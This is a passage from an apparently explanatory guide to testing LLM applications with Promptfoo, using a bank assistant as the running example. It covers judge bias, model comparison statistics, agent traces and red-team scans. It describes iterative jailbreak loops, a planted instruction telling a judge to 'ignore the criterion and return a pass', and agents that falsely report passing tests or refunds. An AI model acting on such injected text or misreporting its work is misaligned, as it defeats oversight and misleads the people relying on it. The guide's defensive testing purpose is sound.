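| `answer-relevance` | The answer with the question | The answer describes savings accounts instead |

For `context-faithfulness`, the judge extracts the factual claims from the answer and checks each one against the passages. For `answer-relevance`, a model writes questions that the answer could be answering, and Promptfoo uses embeddings to compare them with the real question.

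An answer can be faithful to the retrieved passages and still be wrong. If the search fetches last year's fee table, an assistant that repeats the old fee scores well on `context-faithfulness`, and only `context-recall`, with the current fee as the expected fact, will reveal the problem. These checks need the retrieved passages, so if the provider is the finished assistant, the bank has to make it return them along with the answer.

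### How reliable the judges are

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compares 21 judges using about 541,000 judgements made in March and April 2026. One of its tests, JudgeBench, has 350 items labelled for objective correctness. GPT-4.1, the usual Promptfoo default in mid-2025, agreed with 75.1% of the labels, while Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 95.6%. The choice of judge therefore matters a great deal, at least on hard questions.

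Judges can also favour an answer because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues showed each judge pairs of answers in both orders, so a judge with no preference for a position would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from half by 0.2 percentage points, GPT-4.1 by 5.3 and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Qwen 3 8B was also highly consistent from one run to the next, so a judge can be consistent and still biased. In Promptfoo, this bias affects `select-best` but not `llm-rubric`, which grades one output at a time.

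The evidence is mixed on whether judges favour longer answers. All 21 judges in that study showed almost no preference for them, with correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges, and most favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. When the longer answer was also more complete, all five chose it at least 88% of the time. The studies used different tests, and Norman and colleagues warn against applying their result to other grading instructions. A team can test its own judge by padding a good answer with filler and seeing whether the score changes.

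Judges also tend to favour their own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied pass-or-fail verdicts on individual criteria, which is how developers often use `llm-rubric`. They chose criteria that a program could verify, so they knew which outputs had failed. A judge could be over 50% more likely to pass a failed output if the output was its own. For example, a judge that passed 20% of other models' failed outputs would pass more than 30% of its own. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

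The bank's configuration file in the previous section has this problem. It compares two OpenAI models with one from Anthropic and doesn't name a judge, so in July 2025 GPT-4.1 would probably have graded its own answers as well as the Anthropic model's.

The wording of a judge's instructions also affects its scores. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions meant to ask the same thing. It also repeated each instruction unchanged to measure how often a judge disagreed with itself without any rewording. Rewording reduced agreement by a further 18.1 percentage points on five-point ratings of a summary's coherence, by 7.4 points when those ratings were converted to high or low, and by 5.7 points on yes-or-no questions about facts. None of the judges came from OpenAI, and nobody independently confirmed that the paired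 instructions were equivalent, so part of the effect could reflect real differences in meaning. A much smaller test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), with ten questions and twenty trials of each, also found that rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict on several questions.

More basically, a judge's verdicts may depend little on the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, with answers by the open models Gemma and LLaMA, and reversed the grading criteria without changing the answers. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did for Gemma and 32.2% for LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, since a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them, although the researchers checked them by hand. Even so, the result suggests that some verdicts reflect a general impression of the answer. A developer can run a similar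 test by giving the judge a few polite, fluent answers that clearly violate the criterion.

In a red-team scan, errors like these also distort the attack success rate, because a judge often decides whether an attack worked.

### Reducing judge error

Like Webster, Promptfoo's guide recommends ordinary code wherever it can settle the question. Code can check whether $12 appears in the records, so the bank doesn't need a judge for that. But Promptfoo runs every assertion in a test case, so the bank would pay for the judge even when a code check had already failed. To avoid that cost, it would have to run the code checks first as a separate evaluation.

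The guide also recommends narrow criteria with a pass-or-fail verdict. The bank could use separate assertions for the explanation of the fee, the dispute deadline and tone, instead of judging whether an answer is good overall. Each failure would then point to a particular fault. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that reducing five ratings to two removed more than half of the effect of rewording, which supports using a pass-or-fail verdict. Narrow criteria do not remove self-preference, which Pombal and colleagues found even with entirely objective criteria.

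The guide suggests using a judge different from the model under test to reduce self-preference. When the bank compares models from OpenAI and Anthropic, a judge from a third company is the obvious choice if it is accurate enough.

Developers can also use several judges and take a majority vote. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority would be right 97.2% of the time. In practice, their mistakes overlap. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. Pombal and colleagues found that groups of judges reduced self-preference without eliminating it. The guide's example uses three OpenAI models, which requires only one API key but gives up much of the benefit. Using three judges also triples the cost of grading.

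Changing the judge helps little if the output being graded can manipulate it. An output might contain an instruction to ignore the criterion and return a pass. At the bank, this could happen if the assistant quoted a payment reference in which a fraudster had written such an instruction. The guide recommends telling the judge to treat the output as untrusted and adding a separate check for such instructions, but acknowledges that wrapping the output in tags is not a security boundary.

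The most informative remedy is to compare the judge's verdicts with people's. The guide suggests collecting 30 to 50 varied examples, labelling each by hand as a pass or fail, and rewording the criterion until the judge agrees with more than 90% of the labels. The developer should then test the judge on new examples, in case the new wording works only on the first set.

The 90% target can mislead. If 37 of 40 labelled answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with 92.5% of the labels without catching a single bad answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p, with the agreement expected by chance, e:

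```
kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e) = (0.925 − 0.925) / (1 − 0.925) = 0
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with people 83% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.45. The bank should therefore include plenty of bad answers among its examples and count how many the judge catches. Forty examples also give only a rough estimate, since a judge that matches 37 of the 40 labels could have a true agreement rate anywhere from about 80% to 97%.

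Judges can change after calibration because suppliers update their models. The guide recommends fixing the judge's version where possible, rerunning the held-back examples every week, and investigating if the average score moves by more than 0.1. The cache has to be off for those runs.

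## Comparing models and testing agents

The bank can run the same test cases on several companies' models, on a model running on its own computers, or on the finished assistant.

### One interface for many models

Each supplier expects requests in its own format, so Promptfoo includes code for each one that builds the request and extracts the answer from the reply. The bank's list of providers could look like this:

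```yaml
providers:
  - openai:gpt-4.1
  - anthropic:messages:claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219
  - google:gemini-2.5-pro
  - ollama:chat:llama3.3
  - id: https
    config:
      url: https://test.bank.example/chat
      method: POST
      headers: { 'Content-Type': 'application/json' }
      body: { question: '{{prompt}}' }
      transformResponse: json.answer
```

The first three lines call models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The fourth runs Meta's Llama on the developer's own machine through Ollama, a program for running open models locally. The last entry sends each question to a test copy of the bank's assistant and takes the `answer` field from the reply. The bank would probably test the assistant in a separate run, because the prompt sent to it should contain only the question.

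Comparing models was an early use of the tool. In September 2023, Willison's *How to benchmark Llama2 Uncensored vs. GPT-3.5 on your own inputs* recommended a Promptfoo tutorial that compared Meta's Llama 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One of the tutorial's assertions failed any answer containing "AI language model", a phrase chatbots often used at the time when refusing requests. The method has changed little since then, although both models are long out of date.

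### What makes a comparison fair

According to *Ian Webster*, a conference profile from AI Engineer, Webster warns that a prompt tuned for one model family may fail on another. If the bank spent six months adjusting its prompt for GPT-4.1, for example, the same prompt might fail on a Claude model. He recommends simpler prompts and a new evaluation whenever a team changes provider. He also thinks adding many special-case instructions can make a prompt worse.

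If Claude does badly on the old prompt, the bank learns that it shouldn't switch models without revising the prompt, but not which model would serve customers better after equal work on both. To find that out, the developers would have to spend similar effort on a prompt for each model, tuning on one set of cases and comparing on another. Running both prompts on both models would also show how much each model depends on its own prompt.

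Unequal settings can also decide the result. If one model has a limit of 200 tokens per answer and the other has 2,000, the first may stop in the middle of an explanation and fail. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* for July 2025 include a `finish-reason` check, which can show whether a model finished normally or reached its limit. Temperature and reasoning effort (how much working a model does before it answers) also matter. Using the same values for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because suppliers don't all define their settings in the same way. The bank should test each model with the settings it would use in the real assistant, and compare cost and speed as well as pass rates.

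The judge should come from a third company, because of self-preference.

The choice of test cases can reverse the ranking. Suppose model A answers 95% of fee questions and 60% of dispute questions correctly, while model B answers 85% and 90%. If disputes make up 10% of the test cases, A scores higher, at 91.5% to B's 85.5%. But if disputes make up 30% of customers' real questions, B is the better choice, with 86.5% correct to A's 84.5%. At Discord, according to AI Engineer, Webster's teams built cases from internal testing and public reports to avoid reusing private conversations. Such cases are realistic, but they probably include too many failures, because people seldom report a good answer.

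### How much a difference in pass rates means

Suppose two models answer the same 50 questions. Model A passes 42 (84%) and model B passes 39 (78%). Another 50 questions would give somewhat different results, and the standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For a pass rate p on n cases:

```
standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

A:  √( 0.84 × 0.16 / 50 ) = 0.052
B:  √( 0.78 × 0.22 / 50 ) = 0.059
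```

The standard errors are 5.2 and 5.9 percentage points, about as large as the six-point gap between the models. If the models had answered two separate sets of 50 questions, the standard error of the gap would be 7.8 points. The 95% range, about two standard errors each way, would then run from A being 9 points worse than B to A being 21 points better.

But the models answered the same questions, so the bank can compare them case by case. A question that both models pass, or both fail, does nothing to separate them. Only the disagreements do, and the same totals can come from very different patterns:

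| Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Neither passes | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3.4 points |
| 32 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 8.2 points |

If only A passes b cases and only B passes c, the formula is:

```
standard error of the gap = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n
```

With so few disagreements, counting them is more reliable than the formula. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and three tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so even the first pattern is weak evidence for A. Six disagreements that all favoured the same model would be much stronger evidence, because that happens by chance only about 3% of the time. The bank would need about 100 cases to see six if the first pattern continued, and about 370 cases for the gap to reach twice its standard error if the second did.

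The second pattern also shows why someone should read the cases, since the models have similar totals but differ on 17 questions. If B's seven wins are all about disputes, the bank may prefer B despite its lower score.

To allow for variation between runs, the bank could run every question five times with the cache off. That gives 250 results for each model, but from only 50 questions. If every question had the same 84% chance of passing on each run, the repeats would cut A's standard error from 5.2 points to 2.3. If A always passed the same 42 questions and always failed the other eight, the repeats wouldn't reduce it at all. Real models usually fall in between. The bank should average each model's five results for each question, then subtract B's average from A's for that question. The standard error of the gap between the models is the standard deviation of those 50 differences divided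 by √50.

Testing many models creates another problem, because the winner's score is partly luck. If six equally good models each had a standard error of 5.2 points and their results varied independently, the best score would be six to seven points too high on average. Using the same questions for all six usually reduces this effect, but the bank should still test the winner on new cases.

### Conversations from a script

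Some failures appear only after several messages. A customer might ask why the bank took $12, then whether she can dispute the charge, and then "How long do I have?", which makes no sense without the earlier questions.

In the July 2025 documentation, Promptfoo handles multi-message conversations with a variable called `_conversation`, which contains the earlier prompts and replies. The developer writes each customer message as a separate test case, and the prompt template inserts the history before the new message. The second request has to include the assistant's actual reply to the first, so the two can't run at the same time. Whenever `_conversation` is present, Promptfoo runs the whole evaluation one call at a time. At five seconds a reply, forty conversations of three messages take ten minutes, even though no conversation depends on another. The bank could keep its conversations in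 a separate configuration file so that its single questions still run in parallel.

By default, all cases with the same provider and prompt share one history, so a question about mortgages could end up in the middle of the dispute about the $12. A developer can prevent this by giving each conversation an ID. The finished assistant, by contrast, keeps its own history, so each message must be linked to the right session. In January 2026, Promptfoo added built-in support for sessions on web endpoints.

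Developers can also write the earlier turns by hand, including the assistant's replies, and test several follow-up questions from the same starting point. These cases can run in parallel, and a bad reply to one question can't affect the reply to another. However, the model might not have given the handwritten replies itself.

### Simulated users

A scripted conversation fails when the assistant does something the script's author didn't expect. For example, the assistant might ask which card the customer used when the next scripted message is "How long do I have?" Strands Agents, which makes another evaluation tool, argues that no fixed set of inputs and outputs can solve this problem, because the right next message depends on the assistant's last one.

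Promptfoo's solution is a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer. The design follows Tau-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools. A copy of Promptfoo's *tau-simulated-user* example from August 2025, well before the OpenAI deal, tests an airline-booking agent with 31 customer personas. The airline's functions are mock versions that return prepared data, so the test needs no real booking system.

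The developer gives the simulated user a situation and a goal. For the bank, the instructions might describe an annoyed customer who wants the $12 back, reveals the date of the purchase only if asked, and will accept a clear explanation of how to dispute the charge. The simulated user writes a message, the assistant replies, and the simulated user responds. According to the December 2026 version of Promptfoo's *Simulated User* page, the conversation ends when the simulated user writes a stop marker, when an error occurs, or after a set number of turns, ten by default. Promptfoo then applies the assertions to the whole conversation. A judge could check, for example, whether the customer learned the correct deadline. Since November 2025, developers have also been able to supply the opening messages, which helps reproduce a failure that occurs late in a conversation.

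The results depend on how well the model plays a customer. Potato's *Simulated-User Personas & Multi-Turn Evaluation*, the documentation of another testing tool, warns that default simulated users are too cooperative and make agents look better than they are. At the bank, a simulated customer might give the purchase date without being asked, so the test would not show that the assistant forgets to ask for it. Strands Agents adds that if a simulated user is told only to "act like a user", its behaviour varies between runs, making it hard to tell a real regression from chance.

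That drift also weakens comparisons between models, because two models may start with the same simulated customer and goal but receive different messages by the third turn. Precise instructions reduce the difference, and repeated runs average some of it out. Neither makes the customer realistic, so someone who has read real complaints should review a sample of the conversations.

### Checking tool calls

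In October 2025 Promptfoo added providers for agents built with OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. A provider could then be a whole agent, whose score depends on its tools and surrounding code as well as its model. Promptfoo's *Evaluate Coding Agents* gives the example of asking for a security audit of some program files. A plain model can't open the files, so it only explains how to do an audit, while the same model inside an agent can do the audit.

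The simplest checks on an agent's actions examine the tool calls in the model's output. By July 2025, Promptfoo could check each call against the tool's schema, the developer's description of the arguments the tool accepts. At the bank, this would catch a lookup with no account number or with letters where digits belong, but not one with a valid number that belongs to someone else. To catch that, the bank could write a JavaScript assertion that compares the account number in the call with the one in the test case.

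Promptfoo's release notes for December 2025 add an F1 score for tool calls, listed under the heading "Enterprise". It uses the same formula as the F-score for dispute labels but compares the tools the agent called with the tools the developer expected. Suppose the assistant should call `lookup_account` and `search_fees`, and it calls both but also calls `issue_refund`:

```
precision = 2 / 3 = 0.67
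recall    = 2 / 2 = 1.00
F1        = 2 × 0.67 × 1.00 / (0.67 + 1.00) = 0.80
```

In November 2026, Promptfoo's *Deterministic metrics* page listed a default threshold of 1, so this case fails. A developer can lower the threshold to give partial credit, but at 0.8 the unwanted refund would pass. The score also doesn't reflect the order of the calls, how often the agent makes them or any of their arguments.

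### Traces

Suppose the logged-in customer has account 4471, and the bank hasn't yet restricted its lookup function to the customer's own account. She asks about the $12. The model swaps two digits and requests account 4417, whose owner also paid a $12 foreign-transaction fee last week. The assistant correctly tells her that the $12 was a foreign-transaction fee. The answer contains the right words and amount, and a judge would find the explanation clear. The assistant also called the expected tool, so its F1 score is 1. But it has read a stranger's transactions, and the next customer whose digits it swaps will probably get a wrong answer.

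A trace, which is a record of the steps an application took to produce its answer, would reveal the mistake. Each step, called a span, has a name, a start time and an end time, and can include details such as a tool's arguments. Promptfoo added tracing in June 2025, using the open standard OpenTelemetry. Promptfoo sends an identifier with each request, and the application attaches it to the spans it sends back, so Promptfoo can match them to the test case.

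The application's developers have to do some of this work. In August 2025, Promptfoo told them to install the OpenTelemetry packages and write code that creates the spans. In December it added built-in tracing that uses OpenTelemetry's standard names for model calls. According to Promptfoo's *Tracing*, as of November 2026, the tool automatically records the request to a web endpoint, but the application still has to add any steps behind that endpoint to the trace.

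In July 2025 Promptfoo introduced assertions that count spans, measure how long they take and look for errors. The counting check matches spans by name, so the bank could include the test account's number in the name of each lookup span:

```yaml
assert:
  - type: trace-span-count
    value:
      pattern: 'lookup_account.4471'
      min: 1
  - type: trace-span-count
    value:
      pattern: 'lookup_account.*'
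      max: 1
```

The first assertion requires a lookup of account 4471, and the second allows only one lookup of any account. Together they fail the assistant that read account 4417, even if it noticed the mistake and read the right account afterwards. The second assertion alone would pass a trace with no lookup spans, which could happen if a developer forgot to record them. The bank should name spans this way only in its test environment, or its traces will store customers' account numbers.

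This workaround may have been necessary before the deal. The release notes up to January list no ready-made check for the arguments in a trace, though *Evaluating Codex CLI Agents with Promptfoo* (Vaughan, 2026) described one on 11 April.

Traces can also show that the assistant reached a correct answer by luck. If the fee search times out and the model guesses the right fee, the answer passes but the error check fails. Traces can reveal wasted work too, as in Promptfoo's example of two coding agents that produce the same result after one reads three files and the other reads thirty.

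Traces are most useful when an agent reports on its own work. One example in the coding-agent guide asks an agent to replace an insecure method of storing passwords with bcrypt and then run the tests. The example's JavaScript assertion searches the agent's final message for words such as "bcrypt", "test" and "passed". An agent that wrote "I added bcrypt, but no tests passed" would pass this assertion, as would one that ran no tests and claimed success. The guide recommends tracing when a developer needs to verify what the agent did.

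Checks on an agent's steps can also be too strict. If the bank's test required the assistant to search the fee table before looking up the account, a good answer that used the opposite order would fail. A new model might take fewer steps and be mistaken for a regression. It is usually better to check only the requirements that matter in themselves, such as not reading anyone else's account and not making a refund without approval.

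### What remained hard to test

Small errors accumulate when an agent takes many steps. An agent that succeeds at each of ten steps 98% of the time will complete the whole task only 82% of the time, assuming the failures are independent and it can't recover from any of them. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, so the bank has to measure the success rate of the full task over many runs. Promptfoo suggests repeating a test three times to measure variation, but an agent that fails one run in five will pass all three about half the time.

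More runs can be expensive. According to the same guide, a security audit by a coding agent costs about $0.10 to $0.30 and takes about 30 to 120 seconds. Running fifty such cases five times on each of two agents would cost $50 to $150 and take between one and four hours, running four at a time. That is practical before a major release but not after every edit, and this many runs would be impractical with an agent that works for hours on each task.

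Long tasks are also hard to grade, because a single pass or fail gives little information about where the agent went wrong. In November 2026, Promptfoo's *Evaluate OpenAI Agents (Python SDK)* still handled a long task by putting a list of user messages in one test case and having the developer's own code send them in order. This preserves the agent's memory between messages, but the list is fixed in advance, so the messages can't adapt to the agent's replies.

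Changes in the agent's environment cause a different problem. If the bank updates its fee table between two runs, the same agent can pass the first and fail the second. Mock functions like those in the airline example make runs comparable by keeping the data constant, but they return only what a developer thought to include. A real lookup might take thirty seconds, return four hundred transactions or fail halfway through, and an agent that does well with mock data may handle these cases badly.

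An agent's changes to the world, called side effects, can distort the result of the next test. Suppose the bank uses the same test account to compare two models on a request to refund the $12 fee. The first model issues the refund. The second sees that the fee has already been refunded, correctly refuses to refund it again, and fails the test. Repeated runs have the same problem, and parallel runs can change an account while another test is reading it. A hook can restore the account between runs, but parallel runs need separate accounts.

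The assistant's final message isn't enough to verify a refund either, because the assistant can report a refund that never happened, or issue two and mention only one. The bank would need an assertion that reads the test database after the run. Promptfoo advises developers to keep production passwords and real customer data away from coding agents under test, and to run them in disposable environments without network access. The same precautions make sense for an assistant that can move money, though they prevent the test from catching some failures. If the test environment stores emails instead of sending them, for example, the bank won't find out what the assistant does when the real mail system rejects one.

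## How a red-team scan generates and delivers its tests

In a red-team scan, the bank's developers describe the assistant and choose the risks to test, and Promptfoo uses language models to write the hostile inputs. It then sends each input to the assistant, collects the reply and grades it, much as in an ordinary evaluation.

Promptfoo's July 2025 documentation divides a scan into three commands. `promptfoo redteam init` creates the configuration, `promptfoo redteam run` generates and sends the probes, and `promptfoo redteam report` shows the results. The `run` command combines two others, `redteam generate` and `redteam eval`. The bank can use those separately if its developers want to read the probes before they reach the assistant.

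A configuration for the bank could look like this:

```yaml
targets:
  - id: https
    label: bank-assistant
    config:
      url: https://test.bank.example/chat
      method: POST
      headers:
        Content-Type: application/json
        Authorization: 'Bearer {{env.TEST_CUSTOMER_TOKEN}}'
      body: { question: '{{prompt}}' }
      transformResponse: json.answer

redteam:
  purpose: |
    Customer-service assistant for a bank. The user is a logged-in
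    customer who holds account 4471 and no other account.
    Customers may see their own balance and transactions, ask about
    fees and dispute a charge. Only branch staff may issue refunds.
  numTests: 5
  plugins:
    - pii:direct
    - pii:api-db
    - pii:social
    - bola
    - rbac
    - id: policy
      config:
        policy: 'Do not promise a refund unless the records show that staff approved it.'
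  strategies:
    - basic
    - jailbreak
```

The target is a test copy of the assistant, and the `Authorization` line logs in as the customer who holds account 4471. Promptfoo sends the probes from the developer's machine, so it can reach an assistant on the bank's internal network before its public release. In July 2025, Promptfoo supported more than 30 types of target, including bare models, scripts and a browser that types into a chat window. A script can also let Promptfoo test a single part of an agent, such as the step that chooses a tool. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* recommends testing both the whole agent and its parts, because testing the parts helps locate a fault found in the full test.

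### Why the stated purpose matters

Promptfoo uses the purpose twice, to write the probes and to grade the replies.

The purpose description above lets the model that writes the probes write about accounts, disputed charges and refunds, as a dishonest customer would. Without it, the model could only produce general requests for private data. Developers can also add instructions on the vocabulary and situations to use.

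Grading depends on the purpose because the same reply can be appropriate or a serious leak. For example, the assistant can list a $400 hotel payment in Lisbon if it came from account 4471, but listing it is a breach if it came from anyone else's account. The grader therefore needs information about who is logged in and what that person may see.

The purpose is optional. Promptfoo says that it significantly improves both the probes and the grading, but gives no measurement. Its longest example of a purpose, for a healthcare assistant, lists the features, the data the assistant can and cannot access, the types of user, the security measures and some sample identifiers. If the configuration contains the application's prompts, Promptfoo can infer a purpose from them. The bank's prompts are on its server, so the developers have to write the purpose themselves.

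A mistake in the purpose description can affect both the generated tests and the grading. If the developers wrote that customers may see "family accounts", the plugins might never generate a request for a spouse's balance, and the grader might accept a reply that revealed it. Someone who knows the bank's access rules should therefore review the description before the scan.

The July 2025 configuration has one purpose per scan, so the bank would need a second scan with a different login and purpose to test the assistant as branch staff use it. By July 2026, according to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, one scan could include several contexts, each with its own purpose and variables.

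### What the plugins test

Each plugin covers one kind of risk and usually has two parts, a generator and a grader. The generator is a set of instructions that a model follows to write hostile inputs, and the grader is a set of criteria for deciding whether an attack succeeded. Promptfoo's *Custom Plugins* describes both parts, which users must supply when they write their own plugin. A few plugins take their inputs from published research datasets instead of generating them.

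Many plugins test for content that hardly any application should produce, such as hate speech or help with a crime. Others test for business risks, such as the `contracts` plugin, which checks whether an assistant makes commitments that nobody authorised, as the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot did. The bank's six plugins cover personal data, access to records and its own refund rule.

**Personal data.** Promptfoo has four plugins that test for leaks of personally identifiable information (PII). `pii:direct` tests whether the assistant reveals personal details when a user asks for them. `pii:api-db` covers details from a database or another program, such as the bank's account lookup. `pii:session` covers details in session data, and `pii:social` tests whether a user can trick the assistant into revealing details. Writing `pii` in the configuration selects all four. The bank's small example leaves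 out `pii:session`, but a full scan should include it, since many customers will use the assistant at once.

These plugins test different routes to the same data, so one fault can cause failures in several. If the lookup function returns any account the model requests, a direct question and a deceptive one could both expose the same balance, and a single repair may resolve the failures in three plugins.

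The `bola` plugin tests for broken object-level authorization, where an object is a single record, such as one customer's account. This fault occurs when an application checks whether a user may use a function but not whether the user may access the requested record. For example, the holder of account 4471 should be able to look up that account but not another customer's. Promptfoo introduced the plugin in August 2024 for agents with access to internal systems, according to its *New Red Teaming Plugins for LLM Agents*.

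The probes ask the assistant to read or change something that belongs to another user, sometimes with a false claim of urgency or authority. Developers can make the requests more specific by naming the systems the assistant uses. According to Promptfoo's *BOLA (Broken Object Level Authorization) Plugin*, a good reply refuses without revealing whether the record exists. If the assistant replies that account 4417 belongs to another customer, it protects the balance but confirms that the account exists.

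Because `bola` makes deliberate requests for other people's records, it could easily miss the accidental digit swap in the previous section. The bank still needs the trace check to catch that error.

Under **role-based access control**, an organisation gives permissions to roles and assigns each person a role. At the bank, branch staff may issue refunds and customers may not. The `rbac` plugin tests whether the assistant respects such rules, for example when a customer asks it to carry out a refund. A related plugin, `bfla`, tests for broken function-level authorization, which Promptfoo's *Broken Function Level Authorization (BFLA) Plugin* defines as letting users perform operations beyond their privileges. The refund request would suit either plugin. If the refund were on the customer's own account, the request would not suit `bola`, which covers permitted actions on records the user may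 not access, such as a customer looking up account 4417.

In September 2026, Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* listed access-control tests as not applicable to applications with a single user role. The bank shouldn't take that literally, because even if only customers used the assistant, each would have separate records and `bola` would still matter. The July 2025 wording was safer because it exempted only chatbots with no separate user roles and a single tenant, meaning one customer or organisation.

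The `policy` plugin tests a custom rule that the user writes in ordinary language. The bank's rule is that the assistant must not promise a refund unless the records show that staff approved it. A built-in plugin couldn't include this rule, and the assistant could break it without revealing data or using a forbidden function.

In July 2025 Promptfoo advised users to give concrete examples and list likely loopholes. Its sample policy, for an educational assistant, combined several requirements in one text. In 2026 it advised giving each rule its own `policy` entry and naming any exceptions. That is better for the bank because a failure then shows which rule was broken, and the stated exception should stop the grader from marking an approved refund as a violation. If a description of the rule isn't enough to produce good attacks, the bank can write a custom plugin with its own generator. It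 can also supply specific requests through the `intent` plugin.

In July 2025, Promptfoo advertised more than 30 security plugins, and in September 2026 its plugin page gave a total of 157 plugins of all kinds. These figures measure different things, and neither shows how many plugins existed when OpenAI announced the deal in March 2026. Part of the growth came from specialised tests. Promptfoo added a plugin for student privacy in November 2025 and a group for telecommunications companies in January 2026. The September list includes 12 telecommunications plugins, which would be of little use to a bank. It also includes two bundles of tests for coding agents alongside the individual tests in those bundles.

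### Presets for published standards

A developer who doesn't know which plugins to choose can use a preset, a ready-made selection. Some presets follow published lists of risks. The developer writes one name, such as `owasp:llm`, and Promptfoo runs the plugins it has assigned to that list.

| Preset | Published source | What the source covers |
|---|---|---|
| `owasp:llm` | OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | Ten major security risks, including prompt injection |
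| `owasp:api` | OWASP API Security Top 10 | Risks in the interfaces through which programs communicate |
| `nist:ai:measure` | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance for organisations, of which the preset covers the "measure" part |
| `mitre:atlas` | MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of attackers' tactics against AI systems |
| `eu:ai-act` | EU AI Act | Legal duties and prohibited uses |

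The first four presets appear in the July 2025 configuration guide. The EU AI Act preset appears in the 2026 pages.

Some plugins closely match a listed risk. For example, Promptfoo maps the first item in OWASP's API list, broken object-level authorization, to a test for exactly that fault. Other risks don't suit testing by sending messages and reading replies. OWASP's LLM list includes supply-chain vulnerabilities, such as a compromised software component, which may leave no sign in the assistant's answers. Promptfoo says its tool helps with many, but not all, of the ten risks on that list.

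Running a preset does not establish compliance. In item 1.1 of the "measure" part of its framework, NIST asks organisations to select methods and metrics for their most significant AI risks. A scan can be one of those methods, but its results don't show that the bank chose its methods well or that anyone acts on the findings. The EU AI Act's duties depend on what a system does and who supplies it, and for high-risk systems they include documentation and human oversight. The assistant's replies can't prove that the bank has met those duties. Promptfoo also chose which probes to use for each standard, so a clean result means only that the assistant passed those probes.

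Presets still help users avoid overlooking a whole category of risk. The bank would need to remove irrelevant plugins and add its refund rule, which isn't on any of these lists.

### Fixed transformations

Strategies determine how the probes reach the target. By default, each strategy applies to the probes from every plugin, though a developer can restrict it to certain plugins. In February 2026, Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* listed 14 static strategies, 10 dynamic ones and 4 for multi-turn conversations.

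A static strategy changes the form of a probe by a fixed rule, such as encoding the text, altering its characters, converting it to another medium or placing it in a known template. Because the rule is fixed and no attacker model is involved, static strategies are repeatable and cheap to run, so the bank could use them to check an input filter after every change to it. Promptfoo acknowledges that they are also easy to detect and that model makers have often trained their models to resist them. Good results against static strategies are therefore weak evidence that an application would resist an attacker who adapts.

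One of the 14, `basic`, doesn't alter the probes but controls whether Promptfoo sends the originals along with the altered versions. The originals are useful for comparison. If the assistant gives another customer's balance in reply to a plain request, the bank has a basic access fault that can be exploited without altering the request.

The `layer` strategy applies several changes in sequence and keeps only the final version. The `retry` strategy adds probes that succeeded in earlier scans, so the bank can check whether its fixes still work.

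### Repeated refinement by an attacker model

A dynamic strategy uses a language model to improve the probe. The simplest version that learns from the target's replies is `jailbreak`, which has four main parts: an attacker model that rewrites the probe, the target, a judge that rates the replies, and a memory of previous attempts. Promptfoo's *Iterative Jailbreaks Strategy* describes a loop that works roughly as follows:

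1. Promptfoo sends the base probe to the target.
2. The plugin's grader checks whether the reply breaks the rule under test. If it does, the loop stops and Promptfoo records the finding.
3. If the reply passes, the judge rates how close the attempt came to its goal.
4. Promptfoo adds the probe, the reply and the rating to the history.
5. The attacker model uses the history to write a new version, and the loop repeats.

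The grader decides whether the bank has a problem, while the judge's rating only guides the next attempt. If the first attempt succeeds, the loop stops before the judge rates anything, so the highest recorded score is 0 even though the attack worked. Promptfoo tells users to rely on the grader's verdict.

The loop also ends after a maximum number of rounds, four by default. The February 2026 page also describes a token limit, meant to prevent runaway costs. An attack that stops at either limit counts as a failure, but it might have succeeded with more rounds.

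Each round takes up to four model calls, for the attacker, the target, the grader and the judge. One probe can take 16 calls, and the bank's 30 base probes can take 480. Up to 120 of those go to the assistant, which may call its own model twice for each answer if it has to look up an account. Scanning a secure assistant takes more calls than scanning a weak one, because the loop runs to the end whenever the attacks fail.

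The February 2026 page lists the cost of `jailbreak` as high, while the strategy's own page lists it as medium. According to both, it costs much more than a static change. Promptfoo recommends trying it on a few tests and plugins before a full scan.

The results depend heavily on the attacker model, because a weak one may write poor probes and make the assistant look safer than it is. In July 2025 Promptfoo used GPT-4.1 by default and recommended a leading model. It also warned that some providers, including Anthropic, might close accounts used to generate harmful test cases.

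A more elaborate strategy, `jailbreak:meta`, records the types of attack it has tried. When one type fails, it switches to another instead of rewording the same idea. Promptfoo's *Meta-Agent Jailbreaks Strategy* gives a default limit of ten rounds, which could mean 300 requests to the bank's assistant. The strategy also stops if a model judges the target secure, but that judgement is based on a few failed attempts, so the bank shouldn't treat it as proof. `jailbreak:meta` needs Promptfoo's cloud service, while plain `jailbreak` can run without it.

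Both strategies treat each attempt as a standalone message. If the assistant remembers earlier messages, the bank has to give every attempt a new session. Otherwise an early refusal could influence later replies, and the test would no longer measure how the assistant responds to a standalone message.

### Attacks over several messages

Multi-turn strategies carry out the attack over a conversation. They work like the simulated customer in the previous section, except that the model playing the customer is given a hostile goal. After a refusal, some return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.

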